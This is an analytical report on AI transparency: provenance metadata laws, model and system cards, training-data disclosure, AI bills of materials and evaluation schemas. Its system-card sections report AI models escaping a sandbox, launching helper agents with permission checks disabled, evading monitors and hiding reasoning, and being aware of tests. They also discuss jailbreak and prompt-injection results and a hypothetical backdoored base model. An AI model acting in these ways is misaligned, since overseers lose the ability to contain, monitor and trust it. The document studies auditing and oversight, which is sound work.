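The platform then writes its conclusion into the metadata, with its own name or code and another content number. An auditor who obtained a large sample of these files could count how many AI posts the platform identified from existing metadata and how many it had to detect itself. This record resembles the pair of values that Meta stores on whether an ad is political. The Chinese rules don't require a public list of these records or a public detector, so outsiders need the files. The standard allows a signature but doesn't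 require one, so a person who edits the metadata may leave no trace.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers' hidden marks must include, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation or alteration, and a unique identifier. This is considerably more than the EU's code requires. An auditor could use the identifier to recognise the same AI video in posts from hundreds of accounts and count it once.

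The state amended the Act in 2025 to add duties for large platforms from January 2027. They must check uploads for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, tell users when the data shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly remove the data where keeping it is technically feasible. If platforms comply, this should prevent much of the stripping that The Washington Post found, at least for users in California.

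| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required metadata | AI use, under the voluntary code | AI use, provider, content number | Provider, system and version, time, identifier |
| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must read metadata, label posts and add their own record | Must read, show and preserve standard marks from 2027 |
| Public detector | Required | Not required | Required |
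| Public list of marked posts | None | None | None |

A combination of these rules would help an auditor most. California's fields and identifier would make files easy to count, China's platform records would show how each post got its label, and the EU's free detectors would help find marks that no longer appear in the metadata. But a researcher in any of the three places would still have to find the posts before checking them.

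### The case against logging everything

AI companies could log everything their tools produce. Bontcheva and colleagues allow signatories to keep logs or fingerprints, but only in addition to marks. A log would be most useful for text, which is hard to watermark. If a user pasted an AI-written article into a website, the AI company could compare the article with its log and find a match even if no watermark survived.

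A complete log would pose a high privacy risk because people use AI to write medical letters, complaints about employers and messages they never send. A data breach could expose these texts, or a government could demand them. A log of fingerprints would be harder to read, but someone with a leaked document could still test whether a particular company's tool had produced it. If the log were linked to user accounts, the police might then be able to identify the source.

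The code therefore sets strict conditions for any log. The log may cover only the output, and users must be able to control what the company stores and for how long. The company must delete the records once they have served their purpose and respect the confidentiality of journalists' sources. The code doesn't require companies to keep users' prompts. These conditions make sense, but they mean an auditor can't count on a log being complete or still existing a year later.

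China requires AI companies to keep logs only when they provide a copy without a visible label at a user's request. The company must first explain the user's own duty to label the copy, and must keep a record of who received it for at least six months. This record could help investigators trace a deepfake, but it would also let them trace somebody who made a joke about an official. Outside auditors can't use it because it isn't public.

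In the worked example, the authority could not answer its question from a log alone, even a complete one. The log would show what one company's tool had made, but not what people had posted, and it would omit everything from models that people run on their own computers. The authority would still need the platform's posts to compare with the log.

A platform's index of marked public posts would serve the authority better, and it wouldn't need users' names. If somebody deleted a post, the platform could erase the content and the link to the account but keep a record of the date, the mark and whether the post had a label. Auditors could still count the post, though they could no longer check whether the record was correct.

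## Model cards, system cards and training-data summaries

An auditor can learn from a mark on a video that an AI tool made it, but not how the developer tested that tool or what data they trained it on. Developers publish this information in documents about their models. To compare 20 models, an auditor usually has to open 20 of these documents and copy the figures by hand.

### From model cards to system cards

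Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. According to NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a card should describe the model's intended uses and predictable misuses, its training and test data, and any ethical concerns. It should also report performance separately for different groups of people and different conditions.

Separate results for each group matter because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 90% of the people in a test belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority. If a model is right 97% of the time for the majority and 77% for the minority, its overall accuracy is still 95%.

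Many developers cited the 2019 proposal but followed it loosely. In March 2023, Meta's card for LLaMA listed the share of training data from each source, including 67% from CCNet, a filtered web crawl, and 4.5% from the code-sharing site GitHub. Four months later, the card for Llama 2 mentioned only a new mix of public data that excluded data from Meta's own products. OpenAI declined to give GPT-4's size or explain how it had built the training dataset. NTIA found that these differences made comparison difficult, and that readers couldn't tell whether a developer was hiding information or didn't have it.

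System cards describe a whole product, which may combine several models with filters and other safeguards. They have become very long. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, and the reviewer in *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 the system card* admitted skipping parts of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, handles the length by focusing on what is new in each card.

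Finding the right document can also take work. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. In October, it published a separate update on those two models (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026)). Later that month, it gave another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, its own page in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An auditor who read only the September card would miss both October publications.

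### What prose does well

Long documents let developers report findings that nobody expected when the tests were designed and that no schema would have had a field for. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it. It also reports that Anthropic's own monitoring caught very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

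Prose can also stop readers from misusing a number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that two earlier models did worse than Astra at resisting a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI explains that it had generated those prompts specifically to defeat past models, so it expected the earlier models to score lower. Someone who saw only the scores in a database could easily overestimate the improvement.

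OpenAI also reported unfavorable findings in the same card. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. A "monitorability" field with the value "decreased" would omit that caveat.

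But prose also makes it easy to omit a number that a reader needs. Anthropic reports that the worrying behaviour in its internal monitoring occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but the summary doesn't give the total number monitored. That rate would mean fewer than 1,000 cases in 10 million completions, or fewer than 10,000 in 100 million.

Even a precise figure can be hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a result in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model. In 43% of test transcripts, Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. A score of 6 requires evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did. Scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and cases where the model apparently recognised a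 test but didn't act on it.

The 43% therefore isn't the share of transcripts in which the model knew it was being tested. That share could be higher. In the analysis, posted on the forum LessWrong, cheema argues that the card's wording is confusing and that the card barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Publishing a table of the number of transcripts at each score from 1 to 10 would clear up part of the problem.

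### Three questions for two system cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published their cards for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart in September. Both companies have since released newer models, but these two cards make a fair comparison. An auditor might ask which version the company tested, under what settings, and how a safety result compares with the previous model's.

Anthropic is fairly clear about which version it tested. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic notes which one it used in each test. Unless the card specifies otherwise, Anthropic tested the final snapshot, the copy of the model saved at the end of training. But the card describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. That difference could matter a lot in a test of dangerous requests.

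OpenAI names the model and usually explains which safeguards were on. It ran its main safety benchmarks without the extra filters that protect the public product, but left protections for teenagers on when it tested answers to under-18s. OpenAI warns that scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have a different score in the Astra card than in its own.

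A model's name is not enough to identify what somebody tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant without the external filters rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Variants with the full public safeguards refused throughout. An auditor who recorded only "GPT-6.2 Astra, filters off" could have reported a refusal rate of nearly zero or 100%, depending on when they tested.

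Test settings can change a score just as much. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, an attacker gets several attempts and the model passes only if it resists them all. If a model resisted each attempt 99% of the time, and the attempts were independent, it would pass about 90% of tests with ten attempts and 37% of tests with 100. Auditors couldn't reliably compare models using a database that stored these scores without the number of attempts.

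Companies sometimes get the settings wrong themselves. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level (roughly, how much work the model puts into an answer) reported for the model's best result on one benchmark. It also changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Both companies deserve credit for recording their corrections, but OpenAI's log entry gives neither the old values nor the new ones, so an auditor needs a saved copy of the original to tell how much the results changed.

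The comparison with the previous model is easiest to find for OpenAI's result on prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions, for example on a web page, to try to take control of an AI agent. OpenAI reports that robustness to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

An auditor can't recompute this result from the published percentages, or work out its margin of error without knowing the number of attacks. If there were 1,000 attacks, about two succeeded, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be roughly 0.02% to 0.7%. With 100,000 attacks, it would be 0.18% to 0.24%. OpenAI also trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. An outside firm, Gray Swan, ran further tests.

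Anthropic's summary makes most of its comparisons in words. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and an auditor has to turn to page 60 for the results. Anthropic also rates the risk that a model's own misaligned behaviour causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rates Fable 5's risk "very low", while the September card rates the new model's risk "low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. An auditor can compare the ratings across cards but can't recompute them, because they are judgements.

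| Question | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Which version? | Final snapshot by default, with the configuration named | Model named, but older models may be later versions |
| What settings? | Described test by test | Described test by test |
| Better than the last model? | Summary mostly in words, results in later chapters | 96.23% to 99.79% on one prompt injection test |
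| Can an outsider recompute it? | Not the risk rating | Not from the published percentages |

Copying scores from successive cards into a spreadsheet would not produce a reliable history. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because it keeps changing the tests and how it grades them. It has also dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Comparing companies is no easier because Anthropic usually takes rivals' figures from the rivals' own publications or from public leaderboards.

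### Counting what developers leave out

Researchers can measure whether documents cover the expected topics. In a 2024 study, Liang and colleagues did this for 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. They could analyse so many because Hugging Face keeps the cards in one place and suggests a common outline. Developers filled in the training section most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Auditors would probably want the limitations and evaluation sections most.

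The same researchers then wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Downloads of these models tended to rise afterwards, which suggests that developers may benefit from better documentation. But a completed section may be inaccurate, and a program that only counts headings can't detect the errors.

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers from Stanford and other universities score a few large developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and how people use their models.

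The 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so some of the fall from 58 to 40 may come from a harder test and a different group of companies. The index also rewards disclosure itself. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the index doesn't specify what each indicator should achieve, such as protecting copyright or privacy. Two of the index's creators, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, co-wrote the paper.

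### Laws that require published documents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of this reporting compulsory for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the time they release such a model, they must publish a transparency report that covers its intended uses, languages and types of output. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

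California's SB 53 sets no fixed format, and companies can put the required information in a system card. Anthropic's September card has several short entries of this kind, including one stating that Claude outputs only text, and it lists SB 53 among the laws that the company's compliance framework covers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why, so outsiders may be unable to check the most important passages.

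New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to apply from January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Neither state's law gives auditors a table of test results with the same fields for every company.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California's AB 2013 requires one for generative AI systems.

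| Law | Document | Fixed format? | Who can check the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Transparency report for each new frontier model | No, but it lists topics | Attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework | No | State officials |
| AI Act (EU) | Training-data summary | Yes, an official template | European Commission |
| AB 2013 (California) | Training-data summary | No, but it lists topics | No agency named |

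The EU template was published in July 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. Developers post the completed template on their own websites. An auditor can compare companies' answers, but first has to find the pages and work out which companies should have posted a completed template. In 2024, NTIA suggested a better arrangement, pointing to EDGAR, the public database in which US companies file their financial reports.

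After industry groups objected to the AB 2013 bill, lawmakers changed the required "description" of training data to a "high-level summary" and let developers give the number of data points as a general range. The summary must still cover the sources of the data, whether it includes personal information or copyrighted material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

### Three gaps in training-data disclosure

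Shen and colleagues argue that transparency laws for training data fail in three ways. In a specification gap, the required information can't achieve the law's purpose. In an enforcement gap, nobody makes companies publish the information or checks that it's true. In an outcome gap, which they also call an impact gap, even accurate information changes nothing.

They show the specification gap by matching each goal with the least information that would achieve it:

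| Goal | Minimum needed | Do current laws require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Know whether a model used any personal data | A general statement | Yes |
| Know whether it used one person's data | A way to look up that data | No |
| Protect a particular copyrighted work | A way to look up that work | No |
| Judge whether the data represents the population | A random sample or the full dataset | No |

A novelist would learn very little from the AB 2013 summaries published by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's statement covers all its generative AI services and acknowledges that datasets "may include" copyrighted material and personal information. OpenAI lists broad categories, such as public data and data from partners. Anthropic's summary is the most detailed and describes how the company acquired and processed data, but the novelist still couldn't use it to find out whether a particular book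 was included. The California summaries therefore support the argument about specification well.

The gap is smaller in the EU. Under the official template, larger developers are supposed to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content taken. The owner of a news site could check the list for the site's address. A match would be useful evidence, but it wouldn't show which articles the developer used, and a site that isn't listed could still be among the other 90%.

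Enforcement is weak in California. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to use the state's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU's maximum fine is far higher, the same as for failing to mark AI output. Californians can sue, but they must show that the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can't collect the penalties. Full disclosure might also give copyright owners the evidence for a much larger lawsuit, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than complying with it, as Shen and colleagues point out.

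Food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI documentation, show how inaccurate disclosures can be when nobody checks them. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. Regulators later abandoned random testing. They could at least determine whether a label was accurate with a laboratory test, but AI auditors often have no equivalent test for disclosures.

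Questioning a model won't reliably reveal its training data. A model can learn from a passage without repeating it, so failing to extract the passage doesn't prove it was absent from the data. A model can also complete a passage word for word that wasn't in its training data, by assembling it from related fragments. An auditor has to check that the developer used everything it listed, and also that it left nothing out. Finding omissions is much harder because the list doesn't show them, just as an auditor can't find missing ads by studying an ad library.

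Some claims are easier to test than others. Anthropic states that its web crawler, ClaudeBot, identifies itself and obeys robots.txt, a file in which website owners list pages that crawlers should avoid. A site owner can compare the server's visitor log with that file. This would reveal violations by ClaudeBot, but not data that Anthropic obtained through another company.

Three OpenAI documents suggest that AB 2013 has had little effect on what the company tells the public about its training data. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* listed public internet data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The company's AB 2013 summary lists nearly the same categories and adds synthetic data. The Astra card from September 2026 is vaguer than either, describing only "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered to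 reduce personal information. These documents don't show whether OpenAI changed how it collects data, which is the outcome that matters.

Shen and colleagues have less direct evidence for this part of their argument. They wrote in January 2026, just after the California law took effect and before EU fines were possible, and they rely mainly on experience in other fields. For example, a US law on sesame labelling led to more foods listing sesame, because companies risked little by declaring too much. Google's "may include" is a similar precaution that covers every service at once, so customers can't use it to choose between them.

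Customers may have little choice if every capable model was trained on the same web pages. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosures to serve journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can analyse them. This is a good reason to require more detail, even if few customers would read it.

xAI objects to AB 2013 for a different reason. It sued in 2025, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech. xAI also argues that the information would help competitors more than consumers. That might be true of a detailed list of datasets, but a summary as general as OpenAI's would hardly help a rival build a model. The more useful a disclosure is to an auditor, the stronger xAI's objection becomes, so lawmakers may have to let auditors look up individual works without publishing the whole dataset.

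Authors can already collect some evidence without the developer's help by planting a "canary", a unique piece of text they can later use to test whether a model trained on it. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one on a web page and keep the rest private. If a later model didn't train on the published string, there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would rate that string as more probable than the other 999. The author needs access to the model's probabilities, and a developer could filter out the string before training. The method also works only for text published with a canary, so it can't help with books that developers have already used.

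## Machine-readable documentation of AI models

Some of a model card's content converts easily into fields. For example, the sentence "We trained version 2.1 on clinic dialogues, starting from Heron 1.3" contains a version, a dataset and a base model (an existing model that a developer adapts, usually by training it further). If every developer stored these facts under the same field names, a program could search thousands of models at once.

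### AI Cards

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposed a short visual summary of an AI system and a version that software can read. Three of the researchers worked at the European Commission's research centre. The card is based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that watches students during exams. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, and Article 9 requires a risk management system. The researchers worked from the Commission's proposal for the Act, so some details may differ from the final law.

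The card has nine sections:

| Section | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| General information | Version, provider, AI techniques |
| Intended use | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer, people affected |
| Key components | Name, version and documentation link for each model or dataset |
| Data processing | Whether the system uses personal data, and what kind |
| Human involvement | Whether people know about the system and can challenge its output |
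| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity, remaining risk |
| Quality | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
| Planned changes | What will change, how often, effect on risks |
| Regulations and certification | Laws and standards the system follows |

The software version stores this information as linked data, in which every fact is a statement with three parts. For Proctify, the example exam-monitoring system, one statement could be "Proctify, has component, SusBehavedModel". A shared vocabulary, the AI Risk Ontology, defines the relations. If the model's developer uses the same identifier for SusBehavedModel, a program can combine the developer's statements with Proctify's.

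An auditor can search linked data with the query language SPARQL, for example to list every system that has a discrimination risk but no measure to reduce it. A related language, SHACL, checks records against rules, such as those that define which uses count as high-risk.

The software version can also hold more detail than the visual card. Proctify's provider finds that the system is less accurate for students with darker skin and raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The visual card only summarises such risks, so an auditor would learn more from the software version.

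There is little evidence yet on how well AI Cards work in practice. Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students, some of whom held notable jobs in government, industry or charities. All thought the cards would help developers and authorities exchange information, but four saw no value in them for communicating with the public. The students gave the cards 66 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They judged the cards from a presentation, which is a much easier test than using them to audit a real system.

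### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already keep a similar record for security, called a software bill of materials. It lists a program's components so that a company can quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA argued in 2023 that these lists should also cover AI models and the data they depend on.

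The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the software security group OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors extended SPDX to AI. They considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, which became part of SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. They made only five compulsory for models and six for datasets, so that real projects could fill them in. The model fields include `typeOfModel`, `hyperparameter`, `limitation` and `energyConsumption`, and the dataset fields include `datasetSize`, `knownBias` and `dataCollectionProcess`.

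SPDX could represent 13 of the 14 kinds of information that the AI Act requires when companies register high-risk systems, all except who took part in testing. In a trial at a large software company, SPDX could supply 60% of the fields in existing model cards. For models from other developers, software could fill in 40% of the fields automatically. Rajbahadur and colleagues helped write the SPDX standard, so an independent test would be more convincing.

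*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compares the CycloneDX 1.6 and SPDX 3.0 formats field by field and finds that both cover a model's name, identifier, version and licence. CycloneDX also has a place for a hash of each file, but the comparison finds no clear counterpart in SPDX. A developer can replace a model's files without changing its name, and a hash would reveal the change. Neither format has a clear place for a signature on the released files.

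In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The list calls for an identifier, version, producer and hash for each model, and a list of the components in each system. A model's ancestry goes in a general description, along with its capabilities and limitations. A separate element can record that one component derives from another, and a program could follow that link much more easily than a description.

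Few organisations seem to produce these records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes limited adoption to low awareness, immature tools, competing standards and the work of keeping records up to date. It cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with ordinary software bills of materials. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) adds that few tools yet produce SPDX 3.0 records automatically.

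### Metadata on Hugging Face

Hugging Face lets developers put structured metadata, including the licence, languages, datasets and base model, at the top of a model card. Programs can retrieve it through an API. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records for 2.9 million public models, then used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX bills of materials for the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads.

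| Information | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Fields that CycloneDX requires | 100% |
| Any description | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Meaningful description | 0.2% |

The perfect score for required fields means very little, because those fields contain details of the record itself, such as its format and serial number. Nearly every record also had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

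The tool probably missed some information that developers had provided. It found no intended uses or evaluation metrics in any of the 97,940 records, although these are standard topics in model cards. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may have affected which fields appear. Their field-by-field results leave out the base model, so the results don't show how often an auditor could trace a model's ancestry.

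### A shared format for test results

Evaluation scores need more context than most model metadata does. Researchers have reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a general knowledge test, because they used different software to run it. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common schema that records such differences and a public database that keeps both scores.

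Each record covers one test run. It lists the model, how the evaluator accessed it and who ran the test, so an auditor can separate developers' own results from independent ones. Other fields hold the settings, the score and whether a higher score is better. An optional file can store every question and answer, which would let an auditor recalculate the score.

Even the name of a measure can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. Some software averages the model's total prediction error, *L*, over tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), while other software averages it over whole words:

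- Perplexity per token = exp(*L* / number of tokens)
- Perplexity per word = exp(*L* / number of words)

For Llama 2 7B, the same total error works out to 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who compared the two figures without knowing their units might conclude that one copy of the model was much worse.

By May 2026, the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, converted from 31 formats. But the settings were often missing. On average across the formats, only 23% of records included the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The platform that ran the model was unknown for 98% of all results. An auditor can therefore find many scores but often can't tell whether they are comparable, and converting old results to a new schema can't recover settings that nobody published.

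### Finding systems built on a faulty model

Suppose an invented company, Example Health, adapts a base model called Heron 1.3 to answer patients' questions. A simplified record for its model, Triage 2.1, could look like this:

```
Model
  identifier         example-health/triage
  version            2.1
  hash of weights    7c1e...
  base model         example-labs/heron, version 1.3
  datasets           clinic-dialogues, version 4

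Evaluation
  run by             developer
  benchmark          Example Medical Quiz, version 2
  questions          1,000
  prompt             5 worked examples
  temperature        0
  score              0.81 (higher is better)
```

The record gives the number of questions, so an auditor can calculate the margin of error, which OpenAI's prompt injection result lacked. The 95% confidence interval here is about 79% to 83%.

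Now suppose researchers discover that somebody planted a hidden backdoor in Heron 1.3. A regulator has collected records for four deployed systems and the models they use:

| Deployed system | Model | Base model in the record | Actual origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking assistant | Triage 2.1 | Heron 1.3 | Heron 1.3 |
| Pharmacy helpline | Triage Mini 1.0 | Triage 2.1 | Heron 1.3, through Triage |
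| School tutor | Finch 4.0 | Blank | Heron 1.3 |
| Tax helper | Wren 2.0 | Osprey 5.0 | Osprey 5.0 |

In SPARQL, with simplified names, the regulator could write:

```
SELECT DISTINCT ?system WHERE {
  ?system  :status     "deployed" ;
           :usesModel  ?model .
  ?model   :basedOn*   :heron-1.3 .
}
```

The first two conditions find each deployed system and its model. The asterisk in the third makes the software follow the chain of base models for any number of steps. The query returns the clinic booking assistant, which is one step from Heron, and the pharmacy helpline, which is two steps away. It correctly leaves out the tax helper.

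But it also leaves out the school tutor, because Finch's developer left the base model blank. The regulator gets a list of two systems that looks complete, with no error message. A second query could list every deployed system whose model has no recorded base, and staff could then contact the developers of those models. Staff would have less work if the schema required developers to enter "none" for a model trained from scratch and "unknown" when they weren't sure.

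The more links a query must follow to reach a system, the more likely it is to miss that system. If developers leave 10% of links blank at random, the query has an 81% chance of finding the clinic assistant, which depends on two links (system to model, and model to Heron), and a 73% chance of finding the pharmacy helpline, which depends on three. One blank can also hide many systems. Without the link from Triage 2.1 to Heron, the query would miss both the clinic assistant and the pharmacy helpline.

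A hash of Finch's files wouldn't identify Heron, because further training changes a model's weights and therefore its hash. The record needs to list Heron separately, ideally with Heron's hash. A company that uses a model through an API usually can't compute a hash, because it never receives the files.

A false entry is harder to catch than a blank one. If Finch's developer had entered Osprey 5.0 as the base model, the record would have passed every format check, and neither query would have found the school tutor. The record would also have passed if the developer had reported a test score of 0.91 instead of 0.81. Format checks can't show that a record is true, so auditors need outside evidence.

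Records made in good faith can also be misleading. Batzner and colleagues reran tests from HELM, a public evaluation project, and found that on one benchmark HELM had recorded empty answers from the model Pythia and scored them as zero. When they ran the model, it gave answers and scored slightly above zero. HELM's official scores were in the correct format but reflected a fault in running the model.

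The regulator in the example also had a big advantage, because it already held records for every deployed system. The SPDX group postponed its deployment fields to version 3.1 because the information was hard to capture. For now, a company could query its own products this way much more easily than an outsider could query a whole industry.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU has a standard form that could supply some of these records, but the public doesn't see the completed forms. The form is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign the code must document everything listed on the form, update that documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

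The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each item. The possible recipients are the EU's AI Office, national authorities and companies that build the model into their own products.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, release date, base models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of authenticity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
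| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Types and sources of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computing power for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Downstream companies should receive their documentation items without asking. They can also request additional information they need to understand the model or comply with the law, and should normally receive it within 14 days. The authorities get their items only after the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, and the request may cover only what is strictly necessary. The AI Office therefore has no standing collection of completed forms to search when somebody finds a faulty base model.

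The code requires developers to publish only contact details for these requests, though it encourages them to consider publishing more. It gives researchers and journalists no right to see any of the items in the table, although the AI Act separately requires a public summary of training data.

Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable argument for keeping detailed training methods confidential. The argument is much weaker for a model's name, release date and base models, since developers already have to give these to every company that builds on the model. Publishing these fields would let outsiders trace many models with little burden on developers.

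Even full publication would leave gaps. The documentation rules exempt many free and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, unless they pose a systemic risk. The form also has no field for test scores, and many of its answers are in prose, including a recommended 400 words on the training process. A program could reliably search the base-model field but would have to interpret the prose answers.

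### The case against fixed fields

Critics of structured documentation can point out that AI changes faster than standards do. The SPDX group started work in 2021 and released its AI fields in 2024. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered a field for a system's level of autonomy, which would help people judge the damage if an attacker took over an AI agent. It left the field out of its minimum elements, noting that countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, such as safety requirements. Auditors therefore can't use those elements to find the most autonomous systems.

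Schemas can add fields in later versions without rewriting old records, as *Every Eval Ever* does. The old records stay usable, but they lack the new fields. If a schema gains an autonomy field in 2027, auditors won't be able to measure how autonomy changed between 2024 and 2026.

Compulsory fields can also encourage box-ticking. As the placeholder descriptions on Hugging Face show, a filled field may contain little information. If customers started to demand high completeness scores, developers could raise theirs with more filler. Batzner and colleagues require few fields and let contributors omit unknown settings, which reduces the temptation to invent an answer. The resulting database has many gaps, but an auditor can at least see them, whereas an invented temperature setting would look real.

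Prose documentation can also be a box-ticking exercise, as AI companies' vague statements about training data show. Empty answers are easier to find in structured records. Erfan and colleagues could check descriptions for nearly 98,000 models because every description was in the same field.

The most serious objection is that a schema leaves out findings nobody expected, such as Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox. Adding a free-text field helps, but a program can't easily compare the answers. Rajbahadur and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they note that SPDX covers medical device rules well partly because those rules accept general summaries, which fit into free-text fields.

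Developers can avoid much of this loss by publishing both a machine-readable record and a written system card, and linking them. Identifiers, versions, dates and test settings can be recorded as fields with almost no loss, while judgements about risk usually need an explanation. The G7's list includes links from a model's record to its system card and research papers. An auditor could use the fields to choose 20 models out of 20,000, then read their cards in full. The link should lead to a fixed version of the card, because developers sometimes correct their results after publication.

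## Public registers of AI systems in use

To find every system built on a faulty model, an auditor needs a list of the systems that organisations use, which public registers are meant to provide. In New York City, each employer posts a bias audit of its hiring software on its own website, while the European Union is building a central database that AI providers will fill in. The US government already publishes an inventory of its own AI uses, so outsiders have some experience querying one.

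### Bias audits on employers' websites

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that screens job applicants or employees seeking promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The summary must explain where the data came from and give the number of applicants and the selection rate for each sex and racial group. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep the summary and date online for at least six months after last using it. It must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

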